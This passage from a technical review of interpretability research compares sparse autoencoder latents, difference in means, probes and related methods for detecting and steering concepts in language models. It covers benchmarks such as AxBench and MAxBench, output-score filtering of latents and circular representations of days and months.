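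So more than half of the apparent advantage came from reading more of the prompt. The remaining 8.7% may include real advantages for some kinds of concept. Bricken's dataset might be such a case, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have access to it. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum over tokens was only slightly better than using a fixed position near the end of the prompt. They suggest that the model gathers the relevant information at the marker that closes the user's message.

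Gallifant and colleagues reported another positive result in 2025, on datasets related to safety. They also pooled over tokens, but they used every latent in the dictionary instead of a selected few, and set each latent to 1 if its value exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues' baselines used only a single token, so the comparison has the same weakness. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the threshold to 128 latents on their own datasets, the results got worse. They didn't repeat the whole procedure, so they haven't ruled out that using the full dictionary helps.

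### Finding faults in the data

Latents may be more useful for examining a dataset than for classifying it. The question marks in the DeepMind data are one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

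They found many confounds of this sort. A latent for strings of numbers classified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78. Another latent scored about 0.99 on each of three news topics, apparently because it responded to text length. A high AUROC on an existing dataset can therefore be as misleading as one on AxBench's generated texts.

CoLA is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The output of one SAE latent often differed from these labels. In many of these cases, such as "He will can go", the sentence was ungrammatical but labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Both the probe and the logistic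 regression had been trained on the faulty labels, unlike the latent's direction.

This is a narrow advantage of directions learned without labels. Across all the sentences, the latent, the probes and the original labels had about the same accuracy. Logistic regression could also find the label errors, by listing sentences that were labelled grammatical but that it classified as ungrammatical with high confidence. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression for ChatGPT texts over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same confound as the latent had.

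However, a labelled direction combines everything that separates the two classes into one score, so a strong pattern can hide a weaker one. Latents can reveal several patterns separately, and for public autoencoders the descriptions and example passages are already available. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the missing question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data.

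### Newer autoencoders

The low scores might be due to early autoencoder designs rather than to the method itself. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, each trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs were slightly better classifiers, but results varied so much between datasets that the trend wasn't statistically significant. Over the same period, autoencoders had become clearly better at reconstructing activations accurately with few latents, but little of that improvement carried over to concept detection.

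There is less evidence about designs from 2025 and 2026. Stanford NLP accepts new entries to the AxBench leaderboard. By April 2026, the steering table had several, including methods that choose latents differently, but the detection table still listed the original 12 methods with their original scores.

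## Benchmarks of steering

Wu and colleagues tested AxBench's directions on steering as well as detection. Difference in means beat the sparse autoencoder latents on both tasks, but the linear probe, which had tied with difference in means at detection, steered worse than either. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with any direction.

### How AxBench scores a steered answer

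The test uses ordinary user requests from a collection called Alpaca-Eval. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten requests and had the model answer each one in up to 128 tokens while they added the concept's direction to its activations. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

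score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0.

Suppose the direction is for baseball and the request is for a soup recipe. A well-written recipe for soup to eat at a baseball game gets three ratings of 2 and scores 2. If the writing is clumsy, the fluency rating drops to 1 and the score to 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the model describes a famous game instead of giving a recipe, the instruction rating is 0 and so is the score, although the ordinary average of 2, 0 and 2 is 1.33. A good recipe that never mentions baseball also scores 0. A direction can therefore fail because it is too weak to bring in the concept or so strong that the model stops following the request.

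An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a method's average depends mostly on how many of its answers score above zero. Difference in means averages 0.239, which implies that between 12% and 24% of its answers did.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each method and concept. They chose the best factor on five of the ten requests and measured the score on the other five. With every method, a larger factor lowered the instruction rating. The concept rating mostly kept rising with the factor in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell. The best factor balances these effects, and five answers per factor is a small sample for choosing it.

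### The scores

The last column of the table is the win rate, the share of concepts on which a method beats the basic sparse autoencoder entry, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
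| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

For prompting, Wu and colleagues have a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. ReFT-r1, introduced in the AxBench paper, steers by adding a single vector, as difference in means does.

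Difference in means has a 45% higher average score than the latents, but its win rate is only 58.7%. One likely reason is that both methods often score zero on the same concept, which counts as a tie. The lead comes mainly from the earlier layer of each model, where it is 0.120 and 0.131, compared with 0.027 and 0.018 in the later layers. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to steer the chat version with autoencoders trained on the base model. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap is about as large in the 9B model.

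Prompting is the only method in the table that improves greatly with the larger model. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow written instructions. They describe steering through latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe matched difference in means at detection, but its steering score was less than half as high. Wu and colleagues didn't test why. One possible reason is that a probe, like Fisher's discriminant, tilts away from the concept's direction to cancel noise.

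The tilt of a probe's vector does more harm in steering than in detection. Suppose the vector, scaled to length one, has a component of 0.2 along the direction the concept adds to activations. Moving an activation 5 units along the concept's direction then takes a step of length 25, which also moves the activation about 24.5 units perpendicular to that direction. A small steering factor barely introduces the concept, while a large one changes so much else that fluency and relevance suffer.

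The step size may add to the problem, because in AxBench it depends on the largest detection score for the concept. A probe that avoids the directions in which activations vary most could have small detection scores even when it ranks texts well. In that case, all 14 factors might give steps that are too short.

Neither explanation applies directly to SAE-A, because a latent has separate vectors for detecting and steering. Using labels to choose the latents that responded most reliably to each concept greatly improved detection, but it lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

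### Training one direction for both jobs

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, uses the same labelled texts as difference in means but also uses the model's output during training. Its detection score for a token is ReLU(h · w), the dot product with negative values set to zero. To steer during training, it averages the k highest detection scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

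h′ = h + (average of the top k scores) × w

For example, if k is 2 and the four tokens of a text score 0.5, 6, 0 and 4, the top two scores average 5, so the method adds 5w to all four activations. Training adjusts w to lower a loss with two parts. The first is the model's usual loss for predicting text, measured with the vector added, and lowering it makes responses with the concept more probable. The second is a penalty on the detection scores outside the top k, here 0.5 and 0, which trains w to respond to only a few tokens.

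This produced average scores of 0.543 for steering and 0.938 for detection. A supervised steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained only to make the concept's responses more probable, averaged just 0.026 for steering. They left its length free because they had found it hard to steer with at length one, so the detection objective isn't the only difference between the two methods. They still see learning detection and steering together as a promising way to improve steering.

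The result for ReFT-r1 also shows that difference in means is far from the best single direction for steering. This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. ReFT-r1 is trained using the model's response to w, which requires running training through the whole language model.

### Latents that respond and latents that produce

The latents' poor steering score could mean that the dictionary lacks good steering directions, or that AxBench used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue for the second explanation. They distinguish input latents, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce particular words. Automatic descriptions summarise the texts that activate a latent, so choosing latents by their descriptions favours input latents.

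Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each latent. They get this list using the logit lens, which treats the latent's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and applies the matrix that normally turns that activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction would promote most if no later layer changed its effect.

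The input score compares this list with the text that activates the latent. Arad and colleagues collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and pick the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

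P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the amplified latent minus P without it. Suppose the best listed token has a probability of almost zero before the change, and becomes the model's first choice with a probability of 0.8 afterwards. In a large vocabulary the factor in brackets is then very close to 1, so the output score is about 0.8. The calculation needs no labelled texts and, since P is nearly zero without steering, only one run of the model per latent.

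Two latents in Gemma 2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, has a list of forms of the word "primary" and responds strongly to that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

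A few latents have high scores on both measures, but these tend to produce words that commonly follow the ones they respond to. For instance, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. So a latent with a high output score may still not produce the concept in its description.

The scores also depend on depth. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which AxBench uses, is just before the middle of the model's 42 layers, so few latents there should be good at steering.

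In their first steering test, they counted how often the listed tokens appeared in short continuations of 50 prompts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random, rather than by output score, made no significant difference. But this measure uses the same 20 tokens as the output score, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge rates an answer against the concept's description.

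### How much the filter gained

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents from the 9B model and then removed the latents with low output scores. The first row of the table gives the original AxBench scores.

| Latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
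| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the last row with the first. At layer 31, however, three quarters of that improvement was already present in their rerun, before they removed any latents. Compared with the rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different requests, since Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs, or because the language model judge is unstable.

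The filtered latents are hard to compare with other methods because a rerun raised the latents' scores, while Arad and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original AxBench paper. The filtered latents score 0.470 at layer 31, above the published 0.158 for difference in means and 0.401 for ReFT-r1. But those two methods would also beat their published scores if a rerun raised them as much as it raised the latents' scores.

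The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average, because removing a latent removes its concept. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of their random sample of latents from all layers. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a dropped concept, since they still have to find another latent. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method, for example because they have obvious words that the model can insert. Testing this would require scoring difference in means on only those concepts.

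Even so, the filter's effect within the rerun supports the central claim, especially at layer 20. With the same autoencoder and descriptions, latents that change the output in a brief test steer much better on average than latents in general. The output score is a practical way to spot many bad candidates before trying to steer with them.

### The same latent in different contexts

Arad and colleagues computed each output score from a single prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead tested whether a latent has the same effect every time it is active. They used three autoencoder designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For many prompts in which a latent was active, they reconstructed the activation both with the latent and with the latent set to zero, and compared the model's predictions.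 Each comparison gives a vector of the changes in every vocabulary token's score.

They scale these vectors to length one and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. The average is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the predictions in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated. Very few latents in any of the three designs had a consistent direction of effect.

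Part of the variation depends on what the latent does. Hoang and colleagues call a latent value-like if it concerns stable information, such as which country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, the model must find a repeated sequence of random words and copy the word that followed it the first time. A latent that helps with copying will promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another, so no single set of words can describe its effect. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, while those of value-like latents more often stayed within a few directions, though usually more than one.

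The model still relied on the scattered latents. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which words go with which label, removing nine selected latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A latent can therefore be essential to a computation and still be a poor choice for steering the output towards one concept.

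These experiments don't measure steering directly, because they remove latents that are already active, whereas AxBench adds directions to texts that lack the concept. But they suggest that an output score from one neutral prompt may not predict a latent's effect in another context. This variation may not be specific to autoencoders. Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so the different effects arise in later layers. A difference in means passes through the same layers, and Tan and colleagues had found that its effects also vary widely between inputs.

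### Latents matched to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents using the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of automatic descriptions. Someone asking about baseball might tag the post "baseball" and "mlb". They used 11 sites, on subjects from cooking to law, and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

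For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active. The latent predicts a tag when this share exceeds a threshold, which they choose separately for each pair of latent and tag. With a threshold of 0.2, a latent that is active on 30 of a post's 100 tokens predicts the tag. They rate each pair with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the latent predicts the tag for most posts that have it and few that don't. They calculate the score as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand, which penalizes false positives heavily and makes scores for common and rare tags comparable.

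They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs for each site. To steer, they set the latent to a fixed value between 100 and 575. They choose the value for each pair by cross-validation on 20 requests, so they don't score a value on the same answers they used to choose it.

On several sites, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.602 and 0.580 for the 9B model. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the sites, and the good results extended to layer 17. However, they didn't manage to steer well with Llama-3.1-8B and a different collection of autoencoders.

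The LoRA score isn't a fair reference because it comes from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen reran only prompting and the basic autoencoder method on the tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's descriptions, which they attribute to the model understanding simpler labels better. A tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatically generated descriptions, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags.

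They also didn't compute a difference in means for the tags. This would have been straightforward, since each tag already divides the posts into positive and negative examples, and each tag they kept had at least 50 positive posts. AxBench used 72 positive texts per concept. For difference in means, the claim in their title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines therefore rests on comparing scores for different concepts.

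Keeping only the best 50 pairs has a similar effect to Arad and colleagues' filter. A tag enters the test only if some latent matches it well, so the average doesn't show how often the dictionary lacks a suitable latent. A difference in means, by contrast, can be computed for any tag with enough posts. However, the ranking uses how well a latent predicts the tag, and only the threshold on output scores uses the latent's effect on the model, so the selection isn't simply a choice of the best results.

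Tuning the strength for each pair doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Random latents with their standard descriptions also scored about the same in the new experiments as in AxBench, which makes the high scores in Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun harder to explain.

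The selected latents steered better than random latents even when Jørgensen and Hansen gave them their original automatic descriptions, so the procedure had found better latents as well as better labels. With the tags as labels, the selected latents' concept ratings came close to those of prompting, unlike the ratings of random latents with automatic descriptions. Dropping the threshold on output scores made only a modest difference. This fits poorly with the idea that good detectors are generally poor at steering, but these latents had already passed a strict test of how well they matched a topic that people use as a tag.

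The language-model judge can also lower the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly related to the concept but received a concept rating of 0. In one, steering with a latent for "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. In another, a latent for "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish. They also asked Danish undergraduates to rate some answers. The students gave higher ratings than the judge on some scales, but the trial was small and gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method.

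### One latent against one average difference

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, by Jiaqing Xie, compares the two methods more closely by using the same pairs of prompts for both. In each pair, one prompt includes an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, and the other omits it. To find a latent, Xie lists the most active latents at the last token for each kind of prompt and keeps those that appear only in the list with the instruction.

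The test then leaves out the instruction and checks whether steering alone makes the chat version of Gemma-2-9B follow it.

| Target | Written instruction | Difference in means | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 80.00% | 95.56% | 92.22% |
| Upper case | 70.11% | 65.52% | 81.61% |
| JSON | not given | 97.56% | 43.90% |

Neither difference in means nor sparse autoencoders are better overall for steering. The two methods were roughly equal at making the model answer in ten other languages. On prompts that ask for a particular word, the lists of active latents were almost identical with and without the instruction, so Xie found no latent to steer with. A single latent may be too narrow for a format like JSON, which requires brackets, quotation marks and a certain arrangement of content, while a difference in means can combine the directions for all of them.

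The choice of latent mattered as much as the choice of method. Three latents appeared only in the JSON list, all with descriptions related to JSON, and they scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. A search through the descriptions would probably have missed the best latent for upper case, which was described as being about rules and restrictions in user agreements, and one of the two good latents for lower case, which was described as being about audio production.

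Xie also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 towards step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the 2B model solved 5.8% of problems without steering, 13.0% with difference in means and 18.9% with a latent. Difference in means did better in the 9B model, raising accuracy from 22.4% to 58.7%, compared with 52.2% for the latent. On another set of problems, SVAMP, the latent raised the 9B model's accuracy from 64.7% to 70.8%, while difference in means lowered it to 56.0%.

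Most of these effects come from changing how the answer begins. The latent in the 2B model makes answers start with "Since", and adding that word to the prompt gives 18.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering with the latent. In the 9B model, difference in means makes answers start with "First", and adding that word gives 58.2%. The results therefore show which opening word helped more on each set of problems, but are weak evidence of which method better represents reasoning.

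Constant steering towards "Since" could make the model repeat the word endlessly. Xie prevented this by reducing the strength with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, about 119 for the second and 50 for the third. The latent scored best with k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP, and worse with milder decay, so its performance depends partly on this setting. A difference in means that needed a different schedule could look worse than it is.

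### Other ways to use the labels

In AxBench, difference in means steered better than a linear probe. Beaglehole and colleagues found the opposite on one task. They gave Python programs to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and steered the models to rewrite them in JavaScript by adding a vector at every layer. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. Linear and logistic regression did better than difference in means, and a nonlinear method, the recursive feature machine, did best. Beaglehole and colleagues tested 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran correctly, while the other needed one extra bracket removed.

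A recursive feature machine starts by training a predictor f, which can be nonlinear, to tell positive activations from negative ones. At each training example x, it computes the gradient ∇f(x), a vector that points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The method repeats the training several times, using M to weight each direction when it compares two activations. The steering direction is then the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive overall.

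Multiplying each gradient by itself keeps gradients with opposite signs from cancelling. If the gradients are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0, 1/3), which loses the variation in the first coordinate. M has 6 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the earlier example of strong opinions, where the difference in means was zero, this method could find the axis from disapproval to approval. But steering along that axis would make an opinion more positive or more negative, which would only sometimes make it stronger.

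When Beaglehole and colleagues steered the models to translate sentences into Chinese, German or Spanish, all the methods received similar ratings, so the advantage over difference in means didn't extend to human languages. Difference in means uses labels to separate the two sets of activations before averaging them, so a lack of labels can't explain why it did worse on JavaScript, although they group it with unsupervised methods when they explain that result.

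Their experiment differs from AxBench in the tasks, the models and the number of layers they steered, and any of these could explain why regression did better. Still, the AxBench result for linear probes does not always hold. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions from classifiers steer models at all.

### Where the differences come from

In AxBench, ReFT-r1, difference in means and the linear probe had average steering scores of 0.543, 0.239 and 0.098. The gaps come mainly from the directions the methods found, since all three used the same labelled texts, added one vector at the same layer, and had their steering factors tuned on the same requests. The probe did worse than sparse autoencoder latents, which required no labels, so how a method uses labels can matter more than whether it has them.

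It is less certain why difference in means beats sparse autoencoders. At layer 20 of the 9B model, its lead is 0.131. The output-score filter raised the latents' average by 0.253 within one rerun, so better selection of latents could close the whole gap. This is unproven, because part of the filter's gain came from dropping concepts. At layer 31 the lead is only 0.018, which is too small to be reliable evidence about the directions, since two runs of the same unfiltered latents differed by 0.247.

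The automatic descriptions account for some of the latents' low scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and latents labelled with people's own tags did better. But those tags also named easier concepts, at least for prompting. To settle the matter, a benchmark would need to fix its list of concepts in advance, test both a difference in means and a latent chosen by its effect on the output for each concept, and give the sparse autoencoder a score of zero wherever its dictionary has no suitable latent.

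## Concepts with more than two values

A text either mentions baseball or doesn't, but a text about animals can be about lions, frogs or eagles. The difference in means for animals points towards the average animal text, so steering along it can bring in animals without controlling which ones. The problem is clearest for days of the week. In several models, their average activations lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, so the average of all seven is near the centre, which doesn't correspond to any particular day. Comparing one group of days with another can also fail, because days on opposite sides of the circle can cancel within a group, much as approval and disapproval did in the example of strong opinions.

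### Taking every difference between the values

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, extended the difference in means to such concepts. They compute the mean activation for each value of the concept and take the difference between every pair of means:

dᵢⱼ = μᵢ − μⱼ

They collect these vectors in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall, then the largest at right angles to it, and so on. The first k directions become the columns of a matrix L. The concept's region consists of all points

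Lq + b

where q is a list of k coordinates and the offset b is the mean of all the concept's activations.

Suppose the activations have three dimensions, and the means for lions, frogs and eagles are (3, 0, 6), (−3, 0, 6) and (0, 3, 6). The differences are (6, 0, 0), (3, −3, 0) and (−3, −3, 0). The last is the second minus the first, so the differences span only two dimensions. In general, the differences between K means span at most K − 1 dimensions. In the example, the squares of the differences add up to 54 in the first coordinate, 18 in the second and 0 in the third, and the products of the first two coordinates add up to 0. The main directions are therefore (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0). Keeping only the first direction would separate lions from frogs but put eagles halfway between them.

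All three means have a 6 in the third coordinate, so the pairwise differences have a 0 there and capture only how the animals differ. If texts without animals have a mean of (0, 1, 0), the ordinary difference in means is (0, 1, 6) − (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 6), which captures only what the animals share. Adding the offset (0, 1, 6) restores this shared part. Without it, the region would be a plane of points with 0 in the third coordinate, far from every animal.

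The decomposition gives the same directions as a principal component analysis of the class means that weights each class equally. This may help explain why ordinary principal component analysis of the activations performed almost as well in their tests.

### Sampling from a region

Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four chat models. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each value, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". They removed the final word and recorded the activation at the end of the remaining text, where the model should predict that word. They repeated the experiment with different values held out, sometimes a whole category such as birds.

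To test a region, they draw random points from it,

s = Lz + b

where the coordinates in z come from a normal distribution centred on zero. They then move the model's activation part of the way towards each point:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

If the region represents animals well, every point should make the model mention an animal, and different points should make it mention different animals. Five test requests with 30 points each give 150 answers.

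A language model gives each answer AxBench's three ratings and lists the animals mentioned. MAxBench adds a diversity score from 0 to 2, which is the sum of two entropies, one for individual animals and one for categories such as mammals and birds. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each animal's or category's share of the mentions. MAxBench divides each entropy by the largest value expected, which is log 150 for individual animals and log 7 for the six categories plus "other". If half the mentions are cats and half are dogs, the diversity score is 0.14, all of it from the entropy for individual animals. One animal from each of the six categories, mentioned equally often, would score 1.28.

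The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the average ratings and the diversity score. A method that gets perfect ratings but produces only cats and dogs would score 0.46. Averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean makes the formula more lenient than AxBench's, which scores each answer separately. On Gemma-3-1B, the single difference in means scores 1.04 by MAxBench's formula but 0.41 by AxBench's.

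| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Pairwise mean differences | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Random sampling around the mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Single difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
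| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

Pairwise mean differences beat the SAE latents in every model, by margins ranging from 0.10 in Llama to 0.60 in Gemma-3-1B. The latents beat the single difference in means in three of the four models. Prompting is best in the three larger models, as it was in AxBench.

In Gemma-3-1B, the single direction mostly fails by not bringing in the concept at all, rather than by repeating the same few animals or countries. Its concept rating is 0.63, compared with 1.64 for the pairwise method, but its diversity score is 1.42, close to the pairwise method's 1.53. The diversity score depends on the values that do appear in the answers, so leaving out the concept doesn't lower it much.

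For days of the week, the scores are:

| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Pairwise mean differences | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Single difference in means | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

The single direction clearly beats the latents in Gemma-3-1B. In the other models the two are within 0.02 of each other, with the latents slightly ahead in Llama. These differences are smaller than the variation between data splits, so only the Gemma-3-1B result gives much evidence about which does better.

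### How much comes from the offset

The pairwise method samples around the concept's mean, but Appapogu and colleagues gave the single direction and the SAE latents no offset, so samples from these centre on zero. In the animal example, the single direction's samples have the form (0, 0, z), and half of them have a negative z, which points away from animals. This alone could limit the average concept rating to about half of what the direction can achieve.

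The latents have a similar problem, because their activity is never negative but the sampling gives each one a negative coefficient half the time. With four latents, only one sample in 16 has all positive coefficients. The researchers also chose the latents by how well they classify labelled examples, without checking their effect on the output. Arad and colleagues' filter had raised latents' scores in AxBench, so a similar filter might have helped here.

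Moving towards the offset is also closely related to ordinary steering with a difference in means. The steering formula with s = b can be rewritten as

h′ = h + α(b − h)

If h is the average activation of texts without the concept, b − h is the difference in means. For example, moving (0, 1, 0) halfway to (0, 1, 6) gives (0, 1, 3), the same as adding half of (0, 0, 6). The pairwise method therefore includes something like the usual steering step and adds variation around it. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding the single direction in the usual way, but the answers often collapsed to a few values, so they report the sampled version.

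They ran two tests to separate the effect of the offset from that of the directions. When they removed the offset and kept the directions, scores fell in all four models. When they kept the offset and sampled in every direction around it, Gemma-3-1B still scored 1.39, well above its scores with the single direction and the SAE latents. Most of the pairwise method's advantage over those two in that model could therefore come from sampling around the offset.

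The same random sampling scored 0.63, 0.32 and 0.31 in the other models, below both the single direction and the latents. In Qwen, its fluency rating was 0.27 out of 2, so it mostly produced broken text. In Gemma-3-27B, the text stayed fairly fluent, but the concept rating was only 0.36. The offset isn't enough in these models, so the directions found by the pairwise method must contribute a good deal.

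Nobody has reported testing SAE latents that also get an offset at the concept's mean and only positive coefficients, which would settle the matter for SAEs. The mixture of factor analysers provides some indirect evidence. It learns 9,000 regions from unlabelled text, each with its own centre and directions, and uses labels only to choose a region for the concept. It did slightly better than pairwise mean differences in Qwen but worse than the SAE latents in Gemma-3-27B and Llama. So an offset doesn't guarantee that a dictionary learned without labels will do well.

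In Gemma-3-27B, the latents did best on one measure, the number of animals, countries, plants and vehicles they produced that were missing from the labelled data. They produced an average of 56 such vehicles, compared with 20 for the pairwise method. This is plausibly a benefit of training on general text, although in Gemma-3-1B the pairwise method produced more such items than the latents.

A control also raises doubts about what the scores measure in the larger Gemma model. Appapogu and colleagues applied the methods to unrelated nouns such as "king", "door" and "rain", which shouldn't form a coherent region. Some real concepts scored lower than these nouns. Either those concepts don't form flat regions or the methods didn't find the right regions.

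### A circle made of many latents

A sparse autoencoder can represent a concept with several dimensions by using several latents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for such groups. The researchers call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They regard latitude and longitude as separable, for example, because each could vary independently. A circle is irreducible because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually needed at once.

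Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from three of the groups formed circles for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues needed no concept labels for the search, but they still had to recognise the circles among the high-ranking groups, and they found few other groups they could interpret.

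An experiment with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B tested whether models use the circles to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, replacing the position on the circle with that of another day and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

They then compared a plane found from the SAE latents with one found by a probe trained on labelled days. In layer 8 of Mistral, where both planes were trained, the probe plane worked somewhat better. The original answer's score minus the new answer's score averaged −2.58 with the probe plane and −2.01 with the SAE plane, where lower means a stronger effect. But when the researchers used the same planes in layer 6, the probe plane had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane reached −2.32. The SAE plane was more robust, although the researchers still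 needed labels to fit the seven days to positions within it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

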